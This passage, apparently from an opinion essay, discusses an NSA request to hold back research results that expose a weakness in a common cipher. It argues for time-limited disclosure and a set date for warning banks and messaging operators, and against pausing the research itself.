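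The request bypassed the system that the June order had set up. The order's secret test applies to models, but the problem in December was a set of mathematical results. Even if the NSA had declared both companies' models covered, it would still have had no rule for whether people could continue the research or whom the companies should tell. As with the bird flu papers, the authorities were trying to contain knowledge that researchers already had.

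There is a reasonable case for withholding the details for a while. Replacing a cipher in phones, bank cards and industrial equipment takes years, so publishing a practical attack would help criminals long before most users could protect themselves. Meanwhile, a small group could check the results and work out which systems to fix first.

Pausing the research itself is harder to defend. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the work, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If another government finds the same weakness and keeps quiet, a US pause would only delay the defenders. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack, which makes an early warning more valuable.

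The NSA's advice is difficult to judge from outside because the agency both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A secret weakness in a common cipher makes the first job harder but the second easier. The NSA's request may have been entirely about protection. But the people who run banks and messaging services won't know to replace a cipher until they hear about its weakness, so any agreement to keep such findings secret should include a date for telling them.
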